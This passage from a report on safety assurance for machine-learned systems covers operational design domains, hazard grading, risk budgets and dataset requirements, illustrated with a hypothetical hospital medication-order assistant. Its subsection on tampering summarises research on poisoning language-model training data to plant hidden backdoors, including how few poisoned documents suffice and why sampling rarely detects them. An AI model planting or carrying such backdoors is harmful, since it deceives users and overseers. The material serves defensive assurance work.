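EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole system must work and reserves "operational design domain" (ODD) for the learned component. Carmakers use ODD for the whole vehicle, and Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, caution that the two uses describe different things. A carmaker might give "motorways in daylight" as an ODD. In EASA's sense, the ODD of the model that processes the car's camera images would also cover brightness, contrast and blur.

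To relate the model's range to the system's, the developer defines the parameters that matter to the model and traces each to a condition of the whole system where possible, since some parameters exist only at the level of the model. The model's range may be narrower than the system's if the model performs poorly in part of the system's range. It is occasionally wider, because training on a broader range improves performance.

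Suppose the hospital's general wards treat patients of every age, but early trials show that the model writes poor drafts for babies. The integrator limits the model's ODD to patients aged one or over whose age and weight are on record. It also limits the length of the doctor's note, because length affects the model even though it makes no difference to the hospital. EASA lets the range of one parameter depend on another. A weight of 12 kilograms and an age of 40 can each be within range, but a record of a 40-year-old who weighs 12 kilograms almost certainly contains a typing error, so the ODD should exclude the combination.

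Software must then deal with three kinds of request:

- **Inside the model's ODD.** The model drafts the order.
- **Outside the model's ODD but within the hospital's operating conditions**, such as an order for a baby. The baby still needs the medicine, so the software sends the request to a pharmacist, who writes the order by hand.
- **Outside both**, such as chemotherapy, which the hospital never meant the assistant to handle. The system cannot do the job and should alert the staff.

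EASA expects developers to monitor these boundaries while the system is in use, and acknowledges that this is much harder for images and language than for tables of data. For example, a simple program can confirm that a weight has been entered, but it cannot easily tell whether a doctor's free-text note resembles the notes used in testing.

A boundary that exists only in the manual gives little protection. In May 2016 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot died when the car hit a lorry crossing a Florida highway. As Dobbe recounts, US investigators found that the automation could not recognise the lorry. They also found that the car's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods and use the automation against the manufacturer's guidance.

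EASA sets these objectives but does not prescribe how to meet them. Werner and colleagues propose five steps: describe the intended operation, define the operational domain, break down the functions, derive the model's ODD, and use it to guide the model's design, especially its inputs. They tried this on an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress tables too large for current certified aircraft computers. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use. This is encouraging, but one trial cannot show that the extra detail makes a model safer.

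### Finding the hazards

Leveson's definition of a hazard, which Dobbe adopts, separates the state of the system, which designers can control, from the outside conditions that turn it into an accident. For the assistant, an approved order with ten times the right dose is a hazard. The patient's weak kidneys are an outside condition, and the patient's death is the accident. The integrator can try to keep the system from approving such an order, but it cannot control the patient's kidney function.

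Functional hazard assessment starts from the list of functions. For each one, engineers ask what would happen if the function stopped, gave a wrong result or operated when it should not, and whether anyone would notice, then grade the effect. If the dose check stops working and the screen shows the failure, pharmacists calculate doses by hand and orders arrive late. If it marks a tenfold overdose as safe, the pharmacist may approve a fatal order. This false pass is the hazard, and it should be graded as far more severe than a visible breakdown of the same software.

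System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, focuses instead on control. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask whether it could be unsafe because it is wrong, missing or mistimed, or because it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, they look for why a controller would do this and write constraints to prevent it.

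The pharmacist's approval is one such command. Suppose a nurse in the emergency department gives a patient a strong painkiller at 14:00, but the dose does not appear in the ward's records until 14:30. At 14:10 the model drafts an order for the same painkiller, the dose software finds the amount normal, and the pharmacist approves it. The patient receives a double dose, although every component met its specification. In STPA, the approval would count as coming too early. The pharmacist believed the patient had received nothing, and Dobbe notes that accidents often happen when a controller's picture of the process is wrong. The integrator could add a constraint that nobody may approve a strong painkiller until the emergency department's records have arrived.

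A functional hazard assessment might also have found this double dose if someone had thought to ask about late records. STPA directs attention to timing and feedback, but it doesn't produce the severity grades that the next step needs. A team can sensibly use both. Neither method can guarantee a complete list of hazards, and Bloomfield and Rushby count hazard analysis among the most difficult and failure-prone parts of safety engineering.

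### Grading the hazards

An assurance level sets how much rigour and evidence a component needs, based on how bad its failure would be. Aviation's levels run from A, the strictest, to E. The numerical limits below apply to large aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually many deaths and loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |
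| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major: injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor: slight inconvenience or extra work | 1 in 1,000, for reference |
| E | No effect on safety | None |

The car standard ISO 26262 uses the letters in the opposite direction, from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers score how badly people could be hurt, but also how often the driving situation arises and how hard it would be for those involved to avoid harm. Sudden loss of braking is life-threatening, can happen on any journey and leaves the driver with few options, so it gets a D. If at least nine in ten drivers could keep control, the rating would drop to C. Hazards that fall below A need only ordinary quality management.

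A hazard's grade can be wrong if it relies on wrong assumptions about how people will respond. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a flight-control function called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter it. In 2018 and 2019, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly, along with a confusing set of warnings, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the case egregious but typical of modern aircraft accidents.

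In its 2024 paper, EASA says that it will at first accept only learned components with no items at level A or B, and that it will not allow a reduction of level for items inside them. On the aviation scale, a fatal overdose of one patient would be "hazardous", or level B. A hospital regulator that copied EASA's rule would have to decide whether the dose software and the pharmacist justify a lower level for the model. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's latest draft would allow a reduction of one level where AI clearly makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

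### A number or a degree of rigour

Aviation uses two kinds of minimum standard because parts fail in different ways. Engineers can measure how often metal cracks and circuits burn out, so a numerical limit makes sense for them. Software does not wear out, and a coding mistake produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions arise. EASA explains that safety assessments normally assign no failure rate to software.

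Aviation regulators demand rigour from software developers rather than proof of a failure rate. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives at level A, the strictest, 26 at level D and none at level E. At level C, tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting these objectives does not prove that the software fails less than once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years), but it gives engineers grounds to believe that they have removed the dangerous mistakes.

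A learned component fits neither category neatly. Developers can measure how often it is wrong, as they can with hardware, but its errors come from its data and training, not wear. EASA therefore asks for both kinds of standard. It wants learning assurance, meaning planned actions that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process, and a cautious estimate of how often the component will fail. It also concedes that connecting machine learning error rates to a safety analysis is hard and needs more research.

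Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, find that none of the main approaches to AI law in the European Union, China and the United States specifies an acceptable level of risk in numbers. They propose that a public authority first fix a maximum probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers, and that technicians then test whether a system complies. The main attraction is that this separates the value judgement from the engineering one, so the public can debate whether 1 death in a million journeys is tolerable without knowing how neural networks work.

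A first international example may come from the car industry. The Chinese state media article *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026) quotes the researcher Li Bo on a planned standard for AI in cars. The standard would start from a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours of automated driving and divide this among the AI subsystems. China's standards body has only just approved the project. The article does not define a failure, so comparing this limit with aviation's one in a billion would be misleading.

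Dobbe objects to relying on probabilities at all, because a system trained to make bad outcomes less likely still has no guarantee against them. The integrator should therefore use constraints wherever ordinary software can enforce them. For example, a rule that blocks every order without a recorded weight is better than a low rate of such orders. But no one can write a rule that blocks every plausible-looking wrong dose, so the integrator still needs a probability for the errors that remain.

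### A risk budget for the medication-order assistant

Suppose the hospital and the integrator agree that at most 1 dangerous wrong dose may reach a patient per 100,000 orders, where "dangerous" means likely to cause lasting injury or death. In trials, the dose software misses 1 in 10 dangerous errors. Pharmacists, tested separately, also miss 1 in 10. If *p* is the share of orders in which the model drafts a dangerous dose, then:

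*p* × 1/10 × 1/10 ≤ 1/100,000

*p* ≤ 1/1,000

The model must therefore make a dangerous error in no more than 1 order in 1,000. Showing that it meets this limit takes thousands of test orders, which is feasible. Without safeguards, the model would have to meet the limit of 1 in 100,000.

The multiplication is valid only if the two safeguards fail independently, meaning that pharmacists miss only 1 in 10 of the errors that the dose software has already passed, not just 1 in 10 of all errors. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against assuming independence. The integrator has to test for it on the assembled system.

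The budget also assumes that only the model can cause dangerous doses. If faulty software updates and wrongly recorded patient weights used up a fifth of the allowance, the model's limit would tighten to 1 in 1,250.

An average error rate can hide a much higher risk to one group of patients. Suppose children account for 5% of orders and all of the model's dangerous errors. If the model makes a dangerous error in 1 in 1,000 orders overall, it makes one in 1 in 50 children's orders. After both safeguards, a dangerous dose reaches a child in 1 in 5,000 children's orders, which is 20 times the limit. EASA asks developers to look for parts of the ODD where errors cluster, and the integrator should apply the limit separately to children's orders.

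The model still needs its own standard, even with checks around it. In a paper for a conference of regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Safeguards that each miss 1 error in 10 do not meet that condition.

The original figure of 1 in 100,000 has to be chosen, because engineering cannot determine it. EASA's principle is that AI should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional system, so the hospital could begin with its own record of dangerous doses from before it used the assistant. Even at 1 in 100,000, a hospital that processes 2,000 orders a day would give about seven dangerous doses a year, and a hundred such hospitals would give about 730. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that small risks from AI may become intolerable when many users repeat them. They regard the tolerable level as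 a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

### Standards for a model with no fixed use

The limit of 1 error in 1,000 applies to one hospital with particular safeguards. It would be far too loose for a model whose drafts went straight to patients, and it would be meaningless for a model that writes advertisements. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can set a standard for a general-purpose model by itself.

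Drawing on system safety, Dobbe argues that no technical choice about a model can make an AI system safe, because harm depends on how people use it. A draft order for 500 milligrams of paracetamol is routine for an adult and dangerous for a newborn, and the draft does not show which patient will receive it. Dobbe calls large language models "unsafe by design", partly because developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on anything so flexible. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the FAA certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

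Companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have taken a different approach in their published frontier safety frameworks. Each framework names capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. The company tests each new model for these capabilities and commits to stronger safeguards, or to holding the model back, if it reaches a stated threshold. The reasoning is that when a model has millions of users, some will probably try to misuse it. If a single success could kill thousands of people, the supplier does not need to know which user will try, or where.

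European law also sets duties at the model level. As Levy and Perl note, the AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Under the accompanying code of practice, suppliers describe in a Safety and Security Framework how they manage the most serious risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains four responsibilities that each supplier must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assigning them establishes who is answerable for a limit, but a company could fill all four roles and still choose a weak limit.

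Dobbe's own rule for drawing boundaries is a good argument against the claim that no standard can apply to a model alone. If the boundary should include whatever the designers can control, then a supplier is responsible for what its model can do, because it controls the training. Nobody downstream can take over that responsibility. A hospital, for example, has no means of testing a model for knowledge of biological weapons and no reason to try. The supplier also cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them.

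Dobbe's side can reply that a capability threshold already assumes a context. Whether a model gives "substantial help" with a weapon depends on the user's skill, the materials they can buy and what they could already find in a library. The frameworks assume the worst case for each. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it is reasonable to plan for the worst case, as nuclear engineers do when they design for the largest credible tsunami. But they object that nobody explained how the cases were chosen for the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They also think that focusing on malicious users leaves out the harm that ordinary errors can do.

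The reply to Dobbe holds for a small class of extreme dangers, but Dobbe is right about nearly everything else. A capability threshold is an upper limit on what a model may be able to do without extra safeguards. The hospital needs a lower limit on how reliably the model does one task. A model can pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still misplace a decimal point. Suppliers can reasonably take responsibility for the upper limit, but only an integrator with a defined use can set the lower one.

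Bloomfield and Rushby suggest narrowing the gap by working through representative uses of general-purpose models in detail, including the hazards and safety requirements of each. If drug ordering were one of those uses, a supplier could report how often its model drafts a dangerous dose, for which patients, and with what information in the request. The integrator would still have to compare those conditions with its own wards, because a supplier's figure for adults with complete records would not show how often the model drafts a dangerous dose for a child whose age is missing.

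## Evidence about the datasets

The integrator of the hypothetical medication-order assistant limited its model to patients aged one or over whose age and weight are on record. To test the model within that limit, the integrator needs past drug orders for the same kinds of patient. If all the test orders came from adult surgical wards, the model could get a perfect score and nobody would know how it handles orders for children. Datasets therefore need their own requirements, and somebody has to show that each dataset meets them.

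Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learned component. One of its six stages deals with data. They wrote AMLAS mainly for older kinds of machine learning, such as image classifiers, rather than for large language models.

### From operating conditions to data requirements

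The worked example in AMLAS is a detector that finds road signs in pictures from a car's camera. The car's safety analysis requires the detector to identify a stop sign correctly in 95% of the frames recorded within 80 metres of the sign. The engineers use this requirement to derive a minimum score for the model and a list of conditions under which it must reach that score: rain, fog, the angle of glare, the ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and how badly the sign is damaged. The list refines the operational design domain (ODD) and determines which pictures the engineers have to collect.

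AMLAS groups data requirements under four criteria. Relevance is how well the data represents the place and equipment in which the model will work. Accuracy concerns errors in collecting, processing and labelling the data. Balance means having enough examples of each class, here each type of sign. Completeness means that the examples of every class cover all the listed conditions.

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, Hawkins (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, to the same detector. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. The images come from German roads, although the car will drive in the UK. The last column of the table adds questions that an assessor could still raise.

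| Criterion | Requirement | Evidence | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera took them, with comparable performance and the same resolution | Do the height and angle of the two cameras match? |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The team removed signs that the UK does not use | Which UK signs are missing from German roads? |
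| Accuracy | Each box drawn around a sign contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained staff drew the boxes, and someone checked a random sample | How many wrong boxes remain? |
| Balance | Every type of UK sign has the same number of examples | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs | Does the car ever need to tell the merged signs apart? |
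| Completeness | Examples exist for each viable combination of conditions | The team counted the examples and added artificial ones for heavy rain | Does artificial rain look enough like real rain? |

The evidence for relevance is the weakest. Hawkins notes that the images should reflect where the camera sits on the vehicle, but the evidence covers only the camera's performance and resolution. Germans also drive on the right, so most German signs appear on the right of the picture, while most British signs appear on the left. A detector trained on German roads might be worse at finding signs on the left, and nothing in the table would show this. Testing the detector on a few hundred pictures from UK roads would be an inexpensive way to find out.

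### Counting what is missing

Three of the detector's six conditions have four values each and the other three have three, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, that makes 74,304 cases, more than there are images in the whole dataset. AMLAS requires only the viable combinations, which rules out some of these cases, but one picture of each remaining case would still be too few to test anything.

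EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* suggests a similar count. The developer divides the range of each ODD parameter into intervals, which turns the domain into a grid of cells, and counts the examples in each cell. Counting each condition separately is easier but can mislead, because a dataset may contain many pictures with heavy rain and many with low sun but none with both.

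The count also depends on which conditions are listed. Adding snow, with four levels, would quadruple the number of cells and leave most of them empty, even though the pictures had not changed. Completeness is therefore always relative to the chosen conditions. EASA accepts that nobody can list every possible background to an image, and expects judging completeness to take several methods and much expert work.

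Collecting more data cannot fill some gaps in a dataset. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations between April and June 2026. One interviewee worked with crash data recorded by cars. The most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so a team can study 10,000 crashes and still have no data on the worst tenth, which the interviewee estimated accounts for 95% of fatal accidents.

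Practitioners in safety-critical work told Gopinath and colleagues that they judge a dataset more by whether it covers the situations in which the system must behave safely than by whether it resembles the average. Nine of the 16 participants worked in the automotive and safety-critical group, several were recruited through personal referrals, and one researcher did all the coding. The study is good evidence that these problems occur in practice, but it cannot show how common they are.

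### Separate datasets

Developers divide their data according to its job. They fit the model to a training set and use a validation set to compare designs and adjust settings. ("Validation" here has nothing to do with checking that a specification is right.) They judge the finished model on a test set. AMLAS uses different names and adds a stage:

| Job | Name in EASA's guidance | Name in AMLAS |
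|---|---|---|
| Fit the model | Training set | Development data |
| Compare designs and adjust settings | Validation set | Development data |
| Decide whether a candidate is ready for release | No separate set | Internal test data |
| Judge the released candidate independently | Test set | Verification data |

The test set must be independent because a model can memorise examples it was trained on. Developers can also fit a model to the test set without training on it. If they try fifty versions and keep the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. EASA warns that a developer who changes the data or the training after seeing the test results may need a new test set. In Hawkins's example, people outside the development team create the verification data.

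For safety-related uses, EASA says that the test set should share no data point with the training and validation sets. This rule does not stop near-duplicates from being divided between sets. A car's camera, for example, records the same stop sign in many successive frames. Hawkins's team set aside 20% of the images of each type of sign for internal testing. If it chose them image by image, two nearly identical pictures of one sign could end up on opposite sides of the split. The same can happen with hospital orders, since a patient may receive the same drug, with almost the same note, five days in a row. The integrator should put all of a patient's orders in the same set, and preferably also take the test orders from a later period.

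Engineers call this kind of overlap leakage. A search for duplicates and near-duplicates will find some of it. A score that falls sharply on fresh data is also a sign of leakage. If the model drafts 99% of the test orders correctly but only 93% of the orders written the following month, leakage is a likely explanation, though a change in the wards' patients could also cause the drop. If a language model can complete a test question word for word from its opening, that is also evidence of leakage.

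EASA and AMLAS disagree about what the final test set should contain. EASA wants it to follow the real distribution of conditions, while Paterson and colleagues want verification data to include more than the usual share of difficult but realistic cases. The two kinds of test set support different claims, and the medication-order assistant needs both kinds. Children account for 5% of its orders, so a random sample of 10,000 would include only about 500 orders for children, too few to test a limit of 1 dangerous error in 1,000. Suppose the integrator adds 4,500 children's orders, and the model has the same error rates as in the risk budget, 1 in 50 for children and none for adults. The model would then make 100 errors in 14,500 orders, or 1 in 145. To find the rate on the wards, the integrator must weight children's orders by their actual share, which gives 5% of 1 in 50, or 1 in 1,000.

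### Errors in the labels

A label is the answer that the test treats as correct. For the assistant, it might be the dose that a pharmacist judged right for the patient. The integrator can measure label errors by asking a second pharmacist to label a random sample without seeing the first pharmacist's labels, and a third to settle any disagreement. If this finds 10 wrong labels in 2,000 orders, a rate of 0.5%, a test set of 10,000 orders would contain about 50.

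The model's limit allows only 10 dangerous errors in those 10,000 orders. If all the wrong labels are far enough from the correct dose to count as dangerous, a perfect model will appear to make 50 dangerous errors and fail. It is worse if the test counts a dangerous dose as correct, which happens wherever the model's draft matches one of those labels. A model trained on the same pharmacists' records may produce such matches because it has learned their habits.

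Reviewing every case in which the model and the label disagree takes little work and removes the false alarms, but it cannot find the cases in which both are wrong. To find those, the integrator has to check a random sample of the agreements. If experts check 3,000 and find no mistakes, the integrator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong. That is barely enough if the model is allowed at most 1 error in 1,000, because a test cannot establish an error rate much lower than the rate of undetected errors in its labels. The experts must also be independent of the original pharmacists, because people who learned from the same outdated dosing table will agree on the same wrong dose.

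EASA lists annotation errors among the faults a developer must look for, and requires special attention to the labels used as ground truth for the model. It lets the developer set the acceptable rate of these errors.

Some teams use a model to find bad labels. An engineer in the 2026 interviews trains a first model, runs it over all the data, and has people recheck any sequence where the label and the model's output disagree unusually strongly. People could not check that much data by hand. But the model learned from labels of the same kind, so it will miss mistakes that all the labellers made. The method therefore helps correct labels but gives a poor estimate of how many errors remain.

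### Origin, processing and lawful use

EASA expects developers to trace each dataset back to its source through every intermediate version, and to show that they can reproduce each operation on the data. *Data Safety Guidance* (2026), from SCSC, a professional network for safety-critical systems, lists traceability among the data properties whose loss can create a hazard, along with accuracy, timeliness and consistency of units.

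Suppose one of the hospital's wards recorded weights in pounds until 2022, and the integrator's software read every figure as kilograms. A 10-kilogram baby would appear in the data as a 22-kilogram child, so twice the correct dose would look normal. The integrator needs good records to find every order from that ward, correct the weights and identify each model and test that used the wrong ones.

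When data comes from an outside source, EASA lets the developer treat a later stage as the origin, provided it explains how the data was managed before that point. This is sensible, but an assessor then has to trust the developer's account of the earlier stages. Records can also fail inside a single organisation. Gopinath and colleagues heard that teams look after their own source, model or check, while nobody is responsible for the whole chain, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct.

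Developers also need the right to use the data. One participant who worked on foundation models (large general-purpose models) accepted only data with a permissive licence or an explicit contract, and said that being unable to know what is legal can paralyse the work. Participants from the car industry worried more about calibration and representativeness than about privacy law.

Unlawful use of data can invalidate safety evidence. Another participant pointed out that deleting a person's record does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. For example, a straight line fitted through a set of points will still roughly predict a point that someone later deletes. If a court orders the supplier to remove that influence and the supplier retrains its model, the existing test results describe the old model rather than the one in use.

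### Checks for tampering

A developer can compute a digital fingerprint of each file when it arrives and check the file against it later, which reveals any change made in between. The fingerprint gives no protection if an attacker altered the data before the developer collected it. Tampering with training data in this way is called data poisoning. If a model is trained on the public web, attackers can poison its data by publishing pages and waiting for the developer to collect them. One aim of data poisoning is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

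Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had far more clean text to learn from, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training text. With only 100 documents, the attack did not work. These results suggest that larger datasets are not necessarily harder to poison, because an attacker does not need to control a fixed share of the data.

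Reading samples of the data is very unlikely to reveal so little poisoned data. If the poisoned documents were of average length, a person who read 10,000 randomly chosen documents would have less than a 2% chance of finding one.

However, the experiment had a simple target: the backdoor made the model produce gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones, and that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. The result does make poisoning of the data supply more plausible.

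Suppliers also train their models further after the first stage, which might remove a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) follows poisoned models of up to 4 billion parameters through three kinds of later training: on worked examples, on preferences between answers, and by reinforcement learning. It measures how often an attack succeeds on a single attempt and at least once in 32 attempts. An assessor should measure both, because a backdoor that works one time in twenty will usually go undetected in a single trial. The experiments with the least poison, below 0.1% of the training data, used one random seed each, so they don't measure how much the outcome varies between training runs.

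An integrator that fine-tunes a bought model on its own data has a similar weakness, since Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. But the integrator can more easily identify who contributes to its data. A hospital, for example, can list the people and programs able to add notes to its records, whereas a supplier cannot vet everyone who writes on the web.

### Data made or labelled by models

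Hawkins's team had too few pictures of bad weather, so it made more, using simple formulas to add fog and generative AI to add glare and rain. People checked a random sample of the generated images. Artificial images are reasonable for training, but using them in testing creates a new kind of leakage. If the same program makes the rain in both the training and test pictures, a high score may show only that the detector can handle that program's rain. EASA therefore prefers real-world test data, with artificial examples where real ones would be hard to get, such as an aircraft beyond its normal flight limits.

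Artificial data can also make a dataset larger without widening its coverage. One practitioner whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed explained that examples generated from a few real samples cluster around those samples, so they add little information about the boundaries between classes, where a model is most likely to go wrong. But artificial data can have better labels than real data. Another practitioner trusted artificial scenes more than real ones for measuring distance, because outdoor measurements were unreliable and the distances in a computer-generated scene are known exactly.

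The integrator of the medication-order assistant could ask a language model to write 5,000 doctors' notes about children. These would probably be clearer and more complete than the notes a tired doctor writes at night. The generated notes could help in training, but the test should use real ones. Datasets should therefore record whether each example was observed or generated by a model, and whether a person or a model labelled it.

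### What the standards require

EASA's data objectives, which are still guidance, follow the order of the developer's work. The developer writes data quality requirements (DA-04), collects data that matches the ODD (DM-01), checks the labels (DM-02), documents how it prepares the data (DM-03 to DM-05), divides the data into three sets (DM-06) and verifies the data throughout (DM-07).

ISO/PAS 8800, already published for road vehicles, requires developers to define a life cycle for each dataset, from collection to maintenance, and to carry out a safety analysis of the dataset. Engineers look for weaknesses in the data, find their causes and work out which safety requirement each weakness could violate. They then write requirements to prevent or reduce them. The life cycle must also allow the dataset to change when problems appear after the product is in use. Of the documents described here,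 ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to treating a dataset as a component with its own hazards.

The international ISO/IEC 5259 series applies to any industry. Part 2 contains a model of data quality and ways to measure it, according to the summary of the Serbian edition, ISS's *SRPS EN ISO/IEC 5259-2:2026* (2026). Part 3 sets requirements for managing quality but gives no detailed methods or metrics (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3*, 2024). Part 4 describes a process for preparing, labelling and evaluating data, and Part 5 covers oversight by an organisation's leaders. A company could follow the series and still choose weak targets. The European standards body ETSI has also published 18 metrics for data quality. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, reports that trials on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias.

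The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used in high-risk systems, and a European standard, prEN 18284, is meant to supply the detail. According to DIN's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, work began in September 2024, and the standard will define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, by the working group's convenor, Davenport, gives an outline from June 2025 with sections on poisoned data, poisoned labels and retiring datasets. The outline also covers the "semantic independence" of test data, which suggests a stricter rule than sharing no data points with the training data.

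The standard prEN 18284 was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the European Commission blamed the delays to the AI Act standards largely on a shortage of technical expertise. Until prEN 18284 is finished, developers have to decide for themselves what the law's general terms mean for their data.

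### Training data from the web

All these methods begin with a list of the conditions that the data must cover. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model, because its supplier gathers text from a large part of the public web and its users may ask about almost anything. Without the list, nobody can count the examples of each condition or show that the training data is complete.

A supplier can still show how it filtered the data. It can record which sources it used, what each filter removed and how often the filters made mistakes in a sample that people checked. If the supplier says it removed instructions for making nerve agents, an assessor could take a random sample of the remaining chemistry pages and count how many the filter should have caught. This would support a claim about that kind of content, but not that the data is safe in general.

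The supplier can also check for contamination by searching the training data for the questions in its published tests. It can then report the model's score with and without the questions it found. Exact searches miss translated or reworded copies, so finding no match is weaker evidence than finding one.

Test data is easier to assess than training data because it is finite and has a purpose. The integrator cannot tell whether the model learned from enough prescriptions for two-year-olds, but it can count how many are in its own test set and check which drugs and body weights they cover. For a bought model, the integrator therefore does most of the work on completeness with the test data instead of the training data.

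Records of where the training data came from matter most for faults that ordinary tests are unlikely to reach, such as backdoors. If a backdoor's trigger is a rare string of characters, a test set of 10,000 genuine doctors' notes will almost certainly not contain it, and the model will pass. For ordinary errors, the training data mostly stops mattering once the model drafts safe orders in testing, because a good test set will reveal those errors.

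The integrator usually sees none of those records. It does not receive the training text, the filters' error rates, the instructions given to labellers or the share of examples that other models wrote. The law requires suppliers to disclose some information, but a summary of sources is not enough to check any of these things. The integrator has more control over its own test orders. If it takes them from hospital records that were never public and were created after the model was trained, the model cannot have learned from them. Its contract should also forbid the supplier to train on the test orders, or the next version of the model may be trained on them before the integrator tests it.

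## Evidence about the model

The hospital in the medication-order example will accept at most 1 dangerous error per 1,000 drafts from the model. Once the integrator has good test orders, it can check that limit directly by running the model on them and counting the dangerous errors. Counting becomes impractical at the much lower error rates that aviation requires, and it doesn't cover situations missing from the test. Aviation regulators therefore ask both how developers built a model and how well it performs, although the European and American authorities disagree about which matters more.

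### From software checks to learning assurance

Engineers who test conventional aircraft software measure how much of the program their tests have run. Untested code may hide mistakes, so they add tests until they reach the coverage the standard requires. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that this fails for neural networks because every neuron plays some part in processing every input. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage while providing almost no evidence that the network works correctly.

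Learning assurance replaces that measure with objectives for the whole training process. Under EASA's definition, developers must correct errors in training and show that the resulting component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

The definition applies to a "machine learning constituent", which includes more than a model. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, the two bodies drafting aviation's standard for machine learning, defines it as one or more models plus the data processing they need to run. Engineers assess all of these together. In the medication-order assistant, the constituent would include the code that combines the doctor's note with the patient's age and weight, and the code that extracts a drug, a dose and a unit from the model's reply. If the extraction code drops a decimal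 point, 0.5 milligrams becomes 5, and a test of the model alone would miss the error.

### The W-shaped process

The W-shaped process consists of two Vs in a row. In the first, engineers start with the requirements the system places on the constituent, work down through data collection and model design to training, then work back up by checking the trained model against those requirements. The trained model becomes the specification for the second V. Engineers convert it into software that can run on the aircraft, write the code under existing standards such as DO-178C, and test the result on its hardware and then in the wider system.

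The second V exists because the model installed on an aircraft is rarely identical to the one developers trained. Developers train models on powerful computers with tools unsuited to safety-critical equipment, while an aircraft computer has limited memory and processing power. To make a model fit, they may store its weights as small integers instead of floating-point numbers, or remove connections that seem unimportant. Converting the weights can introduce thousands of tiny rounding errors that occasionally change the model's answer. In a neural network, this is more likely than the conversion fault that destroyed Ariane 5, where a single floating-point value was too large for the integer format.

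In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace*, a NASA report written partly to inform the FAA, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) call for evidence of the model's performance during development, when it is finished, and after developers convert it into executable software. EASA likewise expects developers to document every conversion and show that it has not degraded the model. If the hardware or software platform changes later, they must work out which evidence still holds.

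The simplest check is to run the same inputs through both versions and compare the outputs. The acceptable difference depends on the error limit. If a compressed version of the medication model disagreed with the original on 0.1% of orders, those disagreements alone could reach the hospital's limit of 1 dangerous error in 1,000. Someone would have to check how many of them were dangerous.

Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers have to make this comparison after integration, not on individual pieces of software or hardware, because the trained model's behaviour may depend on several pieces working together. An integrator that rents a model over the internet has even less to compare, since it never sees the original. It should test with the same service, settings and instructions that the wards will use.

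### Performance, generalisation and robustness

Performance is the model's score on independent data that reflects its operating conditions. Generalisation is how well that performance carries over to new inputs. EASA wants developers to quantify generalisation by bounding how much worse the model could do on new data than on the data used to build it.

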